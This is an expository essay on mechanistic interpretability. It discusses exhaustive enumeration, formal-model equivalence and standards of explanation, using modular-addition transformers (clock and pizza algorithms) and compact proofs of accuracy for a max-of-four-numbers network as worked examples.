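# Exhaustive state enumeration and formal models as explanations of neural network behaviour

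## What can be enumerated, and what an explanation is asked to do

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function gives good outputs on a set of examples. People choose the training procedure but not the individual weights, so a trained network can do a task well without anyone knowing how it does it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies what happens inside a network between input and output to find out how it works. The field is older than its name, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) links it to work in the 1990s that turned small recurrent networks into finite automata.

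A researcher with a trained network on disk knows every weight exactly, without having to measure it as a physicist would, and can rerun or alter any step of the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this complete low-level knowledge still leaves the network's behaviour mysterious.

Most researchers run a network on a sample of thousands of inputs, alter a few internal values and report the average effect. With a small or very regular network, they can sometimes do better by checking every case or by proving that the network matches a formal model, which is a simpler object with an exact mathematical definition. Exhaustive enumeration means listing and checking every member of a set, so readers need to know which set was checked to understand what the enumeration covers.

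### What the networks compute

A feedforward network takes a fixed-length list of numbers and passes it through layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple function to each entry of the result. The entries are the layer's units, and their values are its activations. A common choice of function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Without a nonlinear function between them, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus constants.

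A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden vector, from each step to the next. At step n it computes h(n) = g(h(n−1), s(n)), where h(n) is the new hidden vector, s(n) is the new symbol, and g is the same function at every step, so the sequence can be of any length. A network's "state" is the values of its internal activations at one point in its computation, which in a recurrent network is the hidden vector.

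Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, keep a separate vector for every position in the sequence. In an attention step, each position computes a score for every position it can attend to. Standard transformers then average the vectors at those positions, giving more weight to higher scores. The simplified version that Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* takes only the vector with the highest score. Feedforward layers then process each position. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) points out that a transformer's state grows with the input, while a recurrent network's hidden vector has a fixed length. This difference matters a lot for counting states.

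### Four things one can list

The obvious things to enumerate are a network's inputs. A network that takes two decimal digits has 100 possible inputs, and a laptop can test them all almost instantly. If the input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, there are 256^784 possibilities, or about 10^1888. A network that reads strings of any length has infinitely many possible inputs.

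For networks of that last kind, an alternative is to list the internal states. Computers store numbers with finitely many bits, so a recurrent network on a real machine has only finitely many possible hidden vectors. Bergsträßer and colleagues state that a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states can represent a network with D units at k bits each. A modest network with 100 units at 32 bits has 2^3200 possible bit patterns, roughly 10^963. A machine that had checked a billion billion patterns every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36 of them. So a digital recurrent network has finitely many states, but that alone does not make listing them practical.

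Enumeration may not need to cover all 2^3200 patterns, because that number is an upper limit and a network may reach only a few of them. One can start from the initial hidden vector, apply every symbol to each new vector, and continue until no new vectors appear, though that may never happen. One can also group nearby vectors by dividing the hidden space into cells, but splitting the range of each of 100 units into just two intervals already gives 2^100 cells, about 10^30. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes this "state explosion" and adds that there is no known method for choosing the right cell size.

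Transformers can be harder to enumerate. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that every fixed-precision transformer of the simplified type they study has an equivalent finite automaton, but the automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained transformer may be much easier to analyse.

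A network with ReLUs can be enumerated by its linear regions instead of its inputs. At any input, each ReLU is either on (passing its value through) or off (giving 0). On all the inputs that share an on/off pattern, the network computes a single linear function, plus a constant. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, and its two units allow four patterns. For positive x, only the first unit is on and the output is x. For negative x, only the second is on and the output is −x. Both are off only at 0, and they are never on together. Two formulas therefore cover every number on the line, which no list of inputs could do. However, n ReLUs allow up to 2^n patterns.

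Finally, one can list candidate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) split an explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the part of the network that carries it out). The "where" is a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections with at least one path from input to output. Fifty connections have 2^50 subsets, about 10^15, and each surviving circuit may have several interpretations, so this too works only for very small networks. While the other lists are used to test a claim about a network, a list of explanations is used to test the standards by which researchers accept such claims, because it can reveal two incompatible explanations that both meet them.

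### Matching a network to a formal model

The formal models in this literature include logic circuits, short programs and hidden Markov models, but the finite automaton is the easiest to picture. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) defines the Moore machine, the type of finite automaton that suits recurrent networks. A Moore machine has a finite set of states with one starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the incoming symbol, and an output for each state. A recurrent network has the same structure, with the hidden vector in place of the state and the function g in place of the rule.

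*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) works through a small example. The network reads strings of the letters a and b and has two units, each either 0 or 1. The first unit switches to 1 at the first a and stays there. The second does the same for b. The network therefore has four possible hidden vectors, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and each becomes one state of an automaton. Suppose, for illustration, that the network accepts a string when both units end at 1. The network and the automaton then accept exactly the strings that contain both letters.

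A network and a formal model are behaviourally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output on every input in that set. They can still compute that output in different ways. For example, a program could store the whole string, then scan it once for an a and again for a b. This program is behaviourally equivalent to the two-unit network on all strings, but the network never stores the string or goes back over it.

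Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation's internal steps, not just its outputs, match the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness and define it over a distribution of data. The intermediate values the explanation gives for each layer should closely match the network's activations at that layer. They use "behavioural faithfulness" for agreement in outputs alone. Their definition allows approximate matches, and Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include an explicit tolerance for each component. Other definitions are stricter. Under causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one, a network either fits the simple model or does not. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this makes partial explanations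 hard to reason about.

The usual way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to intervene on an internal activation and observe the effect on the output. Suppose the two-unit network reads the string "aa", which leaves it at (1,0), and we then overwrite the second unit with a 1. The network now accepts the string, even though it contains no b. The four-state automaton predicts this, because the overwrite corresponds to a jump to its "both letters seen" state. The scanning program has no variable corresponding to the altered unit, so it makes no prediction. Méloux and colleagues score candidate algorithms similarly, making matching changes in the algorithm and the network and measuring how well their outputs agree.

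### How far an agreement reaches

Méloux and colleagues define a circuit's error as the fraction of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's, and the same measure applies to any formal model. The meaning of zero error depends entirely on which inputs were included. A result's covered domain is the set of inputs for which someone has checked or proved it.

If a researcher draws 1,000 inputs at random and finds no disagreement between the model and the network, then, with 95% confidence, the two disagree on no more than about 0.3% of inputs from that same source. This bound is useful, but it allows for exceptions and doesn't show where they might be. If the researcher instead runs every input in a finite domain and finds no disagreement, the run proves that the two agree throughout that domain. This is usually called a brute-force proof, and the only remaining worries are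 bugs and whether the domain was the right one.

A claim about strings of every length, or about inputs unlike the tested ones, needs more than test results. A proof can sometimes establish the claim about length. The two-unit network has four states and reads two letters, so it has eight transitions. Each transition leads to one of those four states, a property called closure, so checking all eight is enough to cover strings of any length.

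There is often no such argument for a shifted domain. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can conclude that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that it will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the refusal). The paper also cites circuits that held up on the test set but proved brittle when the inputs changed.

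### What people want from an explanation

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes in passing that "mechanistic description" has no agreed formal definition. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes one, in which a mechanistic explanation names the variables inside the network and the causal routes between them. It must also locate the behaviour in particular places, be built up from parts, predict new examples correctly, and be testable by intervention. Philosophers of science have longer lists. They most often require an explanation to be true, brief and intelligible to a person, to identify causes, and to predict what happens when something changes.

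It can be hard to tell whether an explanation is true, because two different explanations can each seem to fit. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at contradictory mechanisms. The paper also distinguishes three measures of brevity: the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Gauderis and colleagues measure both truth and brevity in bits, adding the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed wherever it departs from the network. They then look for the shortest explanation whose errors stay within a set limit.

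Much of the current argument is about the demand for causes. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) applies to neural networks a philosophical tradition that explains why something happens by identifying the parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the result. Finding a part that matters is only the start of such an explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers may be able to read information off a network's activations that the network does not use. They also warn that an intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. In their example, suddenly silencing one song region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once because it also upsets circuits downstream, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. In transformers,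 too, later components can partly make up for a disabled one.

Prediction under change means that an explanation should hold for cases it was not built on, including cases chosen to try to break it. Intelligibility differs because it depends on the reader as well as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the original document but does not help anyone understand it. An explanation can also meet some of these demands without clearly meeting the others. A complete table of inputs and outputs is true and predicts perfectly within its domain, but people disagree about whether it explains anything.

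Part of that disagreement is about the level of analysis. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why, which for the two-unit network is deciding whether both letters have occurred. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, here keeping a flag for each letter. The implementation level concerns the physical realisation, here the arithmetic and the chip that carries it out. The scanning program matches the network at the computational level but differs from it at the algorithmic level. Behavioural equivalence is thus evidence about the computational level, while faithfulness, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, belongs to the algorithmic level. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*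 (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that work on one level should guide work on the others. It notes that neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but understood those circuits better only after someone proposed the computational steps that speech requires.

When someone has enumerated a network, or matched it to a formal model, there are then three questions to ask about the result:

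1. Does the enumeration or the formal model explain the behaviour?
2. What does it reveal about the mechanism inside the network?
3. What does it establish about inputs that nobody tested?

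## Addition modulo 113: a network whose every input can be checked

Adding modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this. The numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, and a table with that many entries can list the network's answer to each one.

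The network has one layer. It reads three symbols (the two numbers and an equals sign) and turns each into a list of 128 values, its embedding. Four attention heads bring information about the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, where a feedforward layer of 512 ReLU units processes it. A final matrix gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The numbers are arbitrary symbols to the untrained network, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

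Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,940 or so. The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The reported loss implies that the finished network makes no mistakes. The loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. When the network answers wrongly, that probability is at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.69. A single error among 8,940 pairs would push the average loss above 7 × 10⁻⁵. Nanda and colleagues report an average of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, about 300 times lower. No sums remain untested for this network. The table doesn't cover inputs with the symbols in the wrong order,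 but those have no right answer.

### The algorithm in the weights

The network adds numbers by adding angles, much as one adds hours on a clock. It uses several circles, each with the 113 numbers in a different order. On the circle with frequency k, the number n is at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies that matter: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

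Take 100 + 50 at frequency 14. Since 14 × 100 = 1,400 leaves a remainder of 44 on division by 113, the number 100 sits 44/113 of the way round the circle, at 140.2°. The number 50 sits 22/113 of the way round, at 70.1°. The attention and feedforward layers combine the two using identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) ≈ −0.864
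- sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) ≈ −0.504

These are the coordinates of the point 66/113 of the way round, which is the position of 37. The final matrix then gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). The score is 1 for the right answer and less for any other.

On a single circle, the neighbours of 37 score almost as well as 37, so a small error could produce a wrong answer. The network therefore adds the scores from all five circles. The table below gives the ideal scores for 37 and two wrong answers.

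| Frequency | 37 | 45 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

If the five frequencies count equally, 53 and its mirror image, 21, tie for the highest score among the wrong answers. The score depends only on a+b−c, so the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one is the same for all 12,769 sums. Checking this ideal algorithm takes 112 calculations, one for each possible gap between a wrong answer and the right one. Those calculations prove the result for the formula, but the trained network only approximates these cosines and doesn't weight them equally.

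### How well the reading held up

Nanda and colleagues first used a Fourier transform to split the embeddings into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used five of those six. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, were enough to reproduce the matrix that converts feedforward activations into scores, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along those directions, the formulas for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the activations.

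A network may contain a pattern that it doesn't use, so the researchers also intervened on the network. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing the ten directions from the feedforward activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 feedforward units with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

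Some replacements improved the network. Rebuilding the scores from the five cosines alone cut the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This is good evidence that the network relies on the cosines to get its answers, but it also shows that the formula doesn't describe the network exactly. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores, and the remaining 5% seems to make the network slightly worse. In simpler ReLU networks without attention, the approximation is cruder. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values where a cosine would vary smoothly.

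### Is a complete table an explanation?

A straightforward way to explain why the network answers 37 to 100 + 50 is to give a computation trace, which lists all the arithmetic between input and output. For this network, that means roughly 280,000 multiplications. Traces for every entry in the table would completely account for the network's behaviour, and it is reasonable to ask what more an explanation could provide.

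Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect much more from an explanation. They class the matrix multiplications as an implementation-level account, and they want to explain how a network generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to deal with cases it hasn't seen. They compare a network known only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle, whose predictions come without reasons. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner have also objected to descriptions of networks that are complete but useless.

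This network is a good test of the complaint because it learned from 3,830 sums and then got 8,940 others right. The table doesn't show how learning the first group could lead to correct answers on the second. The trigonometric algorithm does, because every training pair helps to shape the same few waves, and the network then uses those waves for every other pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the mathematical point that shared waves can represent the whole addition table without independent entries.

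The table fails as an explanation because nothing connects its entries. Its length is not the problem, since it needs only about 11 kilobytes, while the network's weights, at 32 bits each, need about 80 times as much. A trace is perfectly faithful because it consists of the network's own activations, so only Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further requirement of compression rules it out.

An older argument against tables comes from the philosophy of mind. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some fixed length and looks up each reply. He argued that it would talk like an intelligent person but have no intelligence of its own, so behaviour can't settle what kind of process produces it. Anyone can write a lookup program for addition modulo 113 that gives the same answers as the transformer on all 12,769 sums, so the argument doesn't face the common objection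 here that Block's machine could never be built because the number of conversations is astronomically large. Changing one stored entry in the program makes one answer wrong, whereas removing one key frequency from the transformer disturbs its scores across the whole table.

There is a serious case for counting a trace as an explanation. A trace proves the output, since each step follows by arithmetic from the weights and the input, and the last step is 37. If an explanation must show that an event was to be expected, a trace does that perfectly. Rerunning the arithmetic with one activation changed also predicts the result of that intervention exactly, whereas the trigonometric account predicts it approximately.

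Mathematicians have argued over similar proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many complained that the proof didn't show why it was true. That proof at least contained a general argument, which reduced infinitely many maps to a finite list. A brute-force proof for the addition network doesn't need such an argument, because the network has finitely many inputs.

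The trace seems to be an acceptable answer to some questions but not others. Running every input is better evidence than the trigonometric account that all the sums are correct, because that account leaves 5% of the variance unexplained and so can't guarantee any particular entry. The trace also correctly explains why the network gave a particular output, though hardly anyone could use that explanation. But 12,769 separate traces don't help explain why the network gets unseen sums right until someone notices what they have in common. One proposal measures this difference by how much shorter a proof can be than the brute-force run.

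The network's training also shows how much can change inside a network while its performance stays the same. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss stayed flat on both training and test pairs. But over this period, when Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from the scores, performance on the training pairs suffered steadily more. The network was moving from memorised answers to the trigonometric algorithm. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) removed the memorised part.

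*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* gives a more extreme example, from networks that failed to generalise because many of their training labels were wrong. Their accuracy was 0.40%, but an idealised model built from the positions of the waves in their weights reached 95.8%. Part of that improvement must come from the idealisation, because its waves are cleaner than the networks' own. Still, the table of a network with such low accuracy would give no reason to look for a working algorithm.

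### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that networks with the same correct table can use different mechanisms. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the algorithm described above, which they named the "clock". A version with fixed attention, which gives every position the same weight, learned a different algorithm.

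The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and trained attention can help with that. The alternative, which they call the "pizza", begins by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The part in the second bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices. The factor in front fixes how far out the midpoint lies and on which side of the centre. The network has to ignore the side, which it can do by taking absolute values, and ReLU units compute those easily. Using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, it can then get from the half-angle to the full one. The final score for answer c is

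|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The clock's score has the same formula without the first factor. For example, 100 + 50 and 77 + 73 both equal 37 modulo 113, and at frequency 14 an ideal clock gives 37 the full score of 1 for both pairs. An ideal pizza gives it 0.82 for 100 + 50 but only 0.014 for 77 + 73, because 77 and 73 are almost opposite each other on that frequency's circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. For that pair, the pizza needs other circles, such as the one at frequency 35, where the score is 0.73.

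Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in their fixed-attention network. With only one circle left in its embeddings, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed at particular values of a−b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the standard network got 100%. When they isolated a circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. A formula can therefore fit a network's scores fairly well even when the network uses a different algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows the same problem with artificial data, where the waves suited to either algorithm account for 81% of the variance in data generated from the other.

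Zhong and colleagues used two measures to sort networks automatically. "Distance irrelevance" is near 0 when the right answer's score depends mainly on a−b, and higher when it doesn't. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. "Gradient symmetricity" compares how a score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The two responses were almost identical in the pizza network (99.37%) and much less similar in the clock network (33.36%). As the researchers strengthened the attention from fixed to fully trained, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched only at stronger attention. Some networks appeared to mix the two.

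Many networks used neither mechanism. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, had embeddings that formed clean circles. The rest arranged their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. A network can therefore produce a correct addition table through at least two known mechanisms and an unknown number of others.

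A more detailed table, listing all 113 scores for each pair, would have distinguished the clock from the pizza, because distance irrelevance can be calculated from the scores alone. But even this table, with about 1.4 million entries, would not be enough to identify the mechanism. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide enough ReLU network with no attention can add correctly if each unit shifts its waves for a and b by independent random amounts. Averaging over many such units removes the dependence on a−b, so the scores look like a clock's even though the units only add waves together and apply a ReLU.

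### One algorithm underneath?

Two papers from 2025 argue that researchers have overstated the difference. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) liken the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

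A prime such as 113 can't be split up in this way, but a network can do something similar with circles. Each unit responds to answers on one stretch of its own circle, a set that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. The numbers 37 and 45 are neighbours on the circle for frequency 14 but almost opposite on the circle for frequency 35, so a network can distinguish them by using both circles. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For 113, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring every wrong answer more than 10% below the right one. They found logarithmic growth in trained clock, pizza and plain feedforward networks.

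They also disagree with Nanda and colleagues about what first-layer units receive. They describe each unit's input as a sum of two waves, cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ′), where φ and φ′ are phase shifts, rather than as products of waves. This description fit the first layers of all the architectures they tried, but they needed products to describe the later layers of deeper transformers.

They claim that the networks share an algorithm in a loose sense. They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which remains the same method whether a program stores its data in a list or a queue. On this view, clock and pizza could still be different circuits that implement the same algorithm. The clock and pizza formulas predict which pairs will be difficult for a network, but the shared algorithm is too general to do so.

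Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded the trained clock and pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the first-layer units at a single frequency. Both networks' points filled a disc, as the pizza requires, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance. The clock network's points would have lain on the rim of a circle if it had already added the angles. Across hundreds of further networks, those with fixed attention and those with trained attention were almost indistinguishable in where their units responded most strongly. In a feedforward network that received the two embeddings side by side, the points instead formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The researchers count this as the same family because flattening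 the torus in the right way gives the disc.

A piece of algebra shows how much follows from the shared first layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied feedforward networks that add modulo 23. Each unit in them used one frequency, had the same phase φ for both inputs, and sent its output to answer c with a weight proportional to cos(wc+2φ). The phases at each frequency were spread almost evenly round the circle. The input to such a unit is

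cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ).

Each unit applies a ReLU, and the result is multiplied by the unit's output weight. When these products are added up, the terms that still depend on φ cancel. The remaining sum is proportional to |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)), the pizza algorithm's score. He and colleagues describe this cancellation as a majority vote among noisy units and argue that earlier work had not fully explained how the units combine.

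So a network built only from such units should have a pizza's outputs. The standard transformer that Zhong and colleagues measured did not fit this prediction well, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for its networks, even further from the pizza's 0.17. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also find some dependence on a−b in clock networks, so the difference may be one of degree, but the shape of the first layer still doesn't explain it. Their shorter account, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, places pizza-like units in the first layer of both architectures and clock-like products in later layers and in the scores.

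The unification is therefore a good account of the first layer and of the general plan of combining a few frequencies. It is a weaker account of how the networks get from there to the answer, and it doesn't cover the networks without circles. The wider field hasn't settled the question either. The 2026 review by Barez and colleagues still gives trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers recovered from grokked networks. McCracken and colleagues also don't know why one-layer feedforward networks learn about half as many frequencies as the modulus when each number has a fixed code, but only a handful when the embeddings are trainable.

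## The largest of four numbers: a brute-force proof and shorter ones

Researchers still disagree about the clock and the pizza partly because they have no agreed way to grade an explanation of a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, then grade the explanation by how short the proof is and how high that minimum is. The baseline is a brute-force proof, which needs no explanation.

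Their network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and four was the longest sequence length for which they could feasibly run them all. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all sequences right, or about 13,000 wrong per network.

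Each network has one attention head, vectors of 32 values and no feedforward layer, so it has only 8,320 weights. With no feedforward layer in the way, one can multiply the weight matrices together in advance and describe the whole network with five tables. Three of them have 64 rows and 64 columns:

- The attention table gives the score that each number gets when a particular number is in the last position, where the network produces its answer.
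- The copying table gives the effect of attending to each number on the score of each possible answer.
- The direct table gives the effect of the last number on the answers when it bypasses attention.

Two smaller tables hold the effects of position, which matter very little. When the researchers set the positional table for attention to zero, average accuracy stayed at about 99.9%.

The network finds the maximum by attending to large numbers and copying them. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. In the sequence 12, 40, 60, 25, practically all the attention goes to 60. In 59, 59, 60, 59, only about 53% does, so the network is more likely to make a mistake when the numbers are close together. The copying table is also unreliable for numbers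 below about 7, but only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

### A general argument and a computation

Each theorem states that a network's accuracy over all 64^4 sequences is at least some number b, and each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a computation C, given any network's weights, returns a number no higher than that network's true accuracy. The second is a complete record of running C on one network. If C returns 0.95, the two parts prove that this network is at least 95% accurate. The record is far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C.

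A computation that always returns 0 gives a valid proof for every network, but the bound is useless, or "vacuous". At the other extreme, the brute-force computation runs all 16.8 million sequences and returns the exact accuracy, which takes about 2^47 (141 trillion) operations. Explanations help design computations between these two extremes. A wrong explanation can't produce a false theorem, because the general argument holds for any weights, but it can produce a low bound.

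The proofs have a small gap because the general argument is about real numbers, while the computer rounds numbers to a fixed number of bits. Gross and colleagues left the rounding errors for future work.

### The cubic proof

The first shortcut is to check only "pure" sequences. A pure sequence contains the maximum, the last number and at most one other value, which may be repeated. The earlier example, 12, 40, 60, 25, isn't pure because 12 and 40 are both extra values. Replacing one of them with the other gives two pure sequences, 12, 12, 60, 25 and 40, 40, 60, 25. If the network gets both right, it must also get the original right.

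To see why, choose any wrong answer, such as 40. For each number t in the sequence, let p be its attention weight before scaling, and let v be the amount by which copying t favours the wrong answer over the right one. Attention takes a weighted average, so its total push towards the wrong answer is the sum of all the pv terms divided by the sum of all the p terms. Suppose 60 and 25 together contribute N to the top of this fraction and D to the bottom. Leaving position aside, the three sequences give:

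- 12 and 12: (N + 2p₁₂v₁₂) / (D + 2p₁₂)
- 40 and 40: (N + 2p₄₀v₄₀) / (D + 2p₄₀)
- 12 and 40: (N + p₁₂v₁₂ + p₄₀v₄₀) / (D + p₁₂ + p₄₀)

The third fraction's numerator is the average of the other two numerators, and likewise for its denominator, so the fraction always lies between the other two, just as a student's overall mark on two tests lies between the marks on each. The direct table adds the same amount in all three cases because the last number is always 25. So if the wrong answer loses in both pure sequences, it also loses in the mixed one. The same reasoning applies to each of the 63 wrong answers.

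The argument about pure sequences keeps the maximum in place with its real weight. Without this, the fact that a weighted average can't be worse than its worst item would give a bound of only 0%, since the worst case would be a network that puts no attention on the maximum.

The same numbers in a different order can get slightly different weights, so the proof must also account for position. Gross and colleagues prove that the worst orders keep equal numbers together, so the computation needs to try only two orders. They then add the worst possible effect of position on copying.

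This leaves about 179,000 combinations of maximum, last number, third number and number of copies, roughly 94 times fewer than the number of sequences. The amount of arithmetic falls much further, by a factor of about four million, because the computation builds the five tables once and then looks up what it needs. The researchers call this the cubic proof because the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here.

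The bound falls to 95.31% because a single failure can disqualify many sequences. Suppose the maximum is 60, the last number is 25 and the other two places hold smaller numbers, so that each has 60 candidates. If 58 of them pass the pure-sequence check, the proof certifies 58 × 58 = 3,364 of the 3,600 combinations. It counts the other 236 as mistakes, although the network may get most of them right.

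### Sub-cubic proofs

A shorter proof can't go through every combination of three numbers, so it has to handle them two at a time and assume the worst case for whatever it skips. Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means removing the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, usually by setting them to zero or to an average value. Gross and colleagues use worst-case ablation, which sets those parts to whatever values would do the most damage. If the network still gives the right answer, this proves that the unexplained parts can't change the answer for that input.

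They apply it first to the third number. When this number is well below the maximum, it gets little attention, so its exact value hardly matters. The computation therefore assumes copying it does as much harm as copying any of the small numbers could. When another number is too close to the maximum for this to work, the proof counts the sequence as a mistake. Such sequences are common. About 6% of all sequences contain a number exactly one below their maximum, and about 45% contain one within nine of it.

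The computation treats the direct table similarly. For each answer, it finds the most harmful last number and uses that number every time, instead of adding the table's effect for every pair of maximum and last number.

Assuming the worst about each part separately can be far too pessimistic, because the worst cases may be unable to occur together. The "mean+diff" trick reduces this problem. Suppose the right answer beats a wrong one by f(x, y) + g(y, z), and we want the smallest possible value of this sum without checking every combination of x, y and z.

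| y | Possible values of f(x, y) | Possible values of g(y, z) | Smallest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 or −8 | 10 or 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The right answer's margin is always at least 1. But if we minimise f and g separately, we get −9 + 0 = −9 and have to count the case as a mistake. These two minima never occur together, because f is −9 only when y is 1 and g is 0 only when y is 2.

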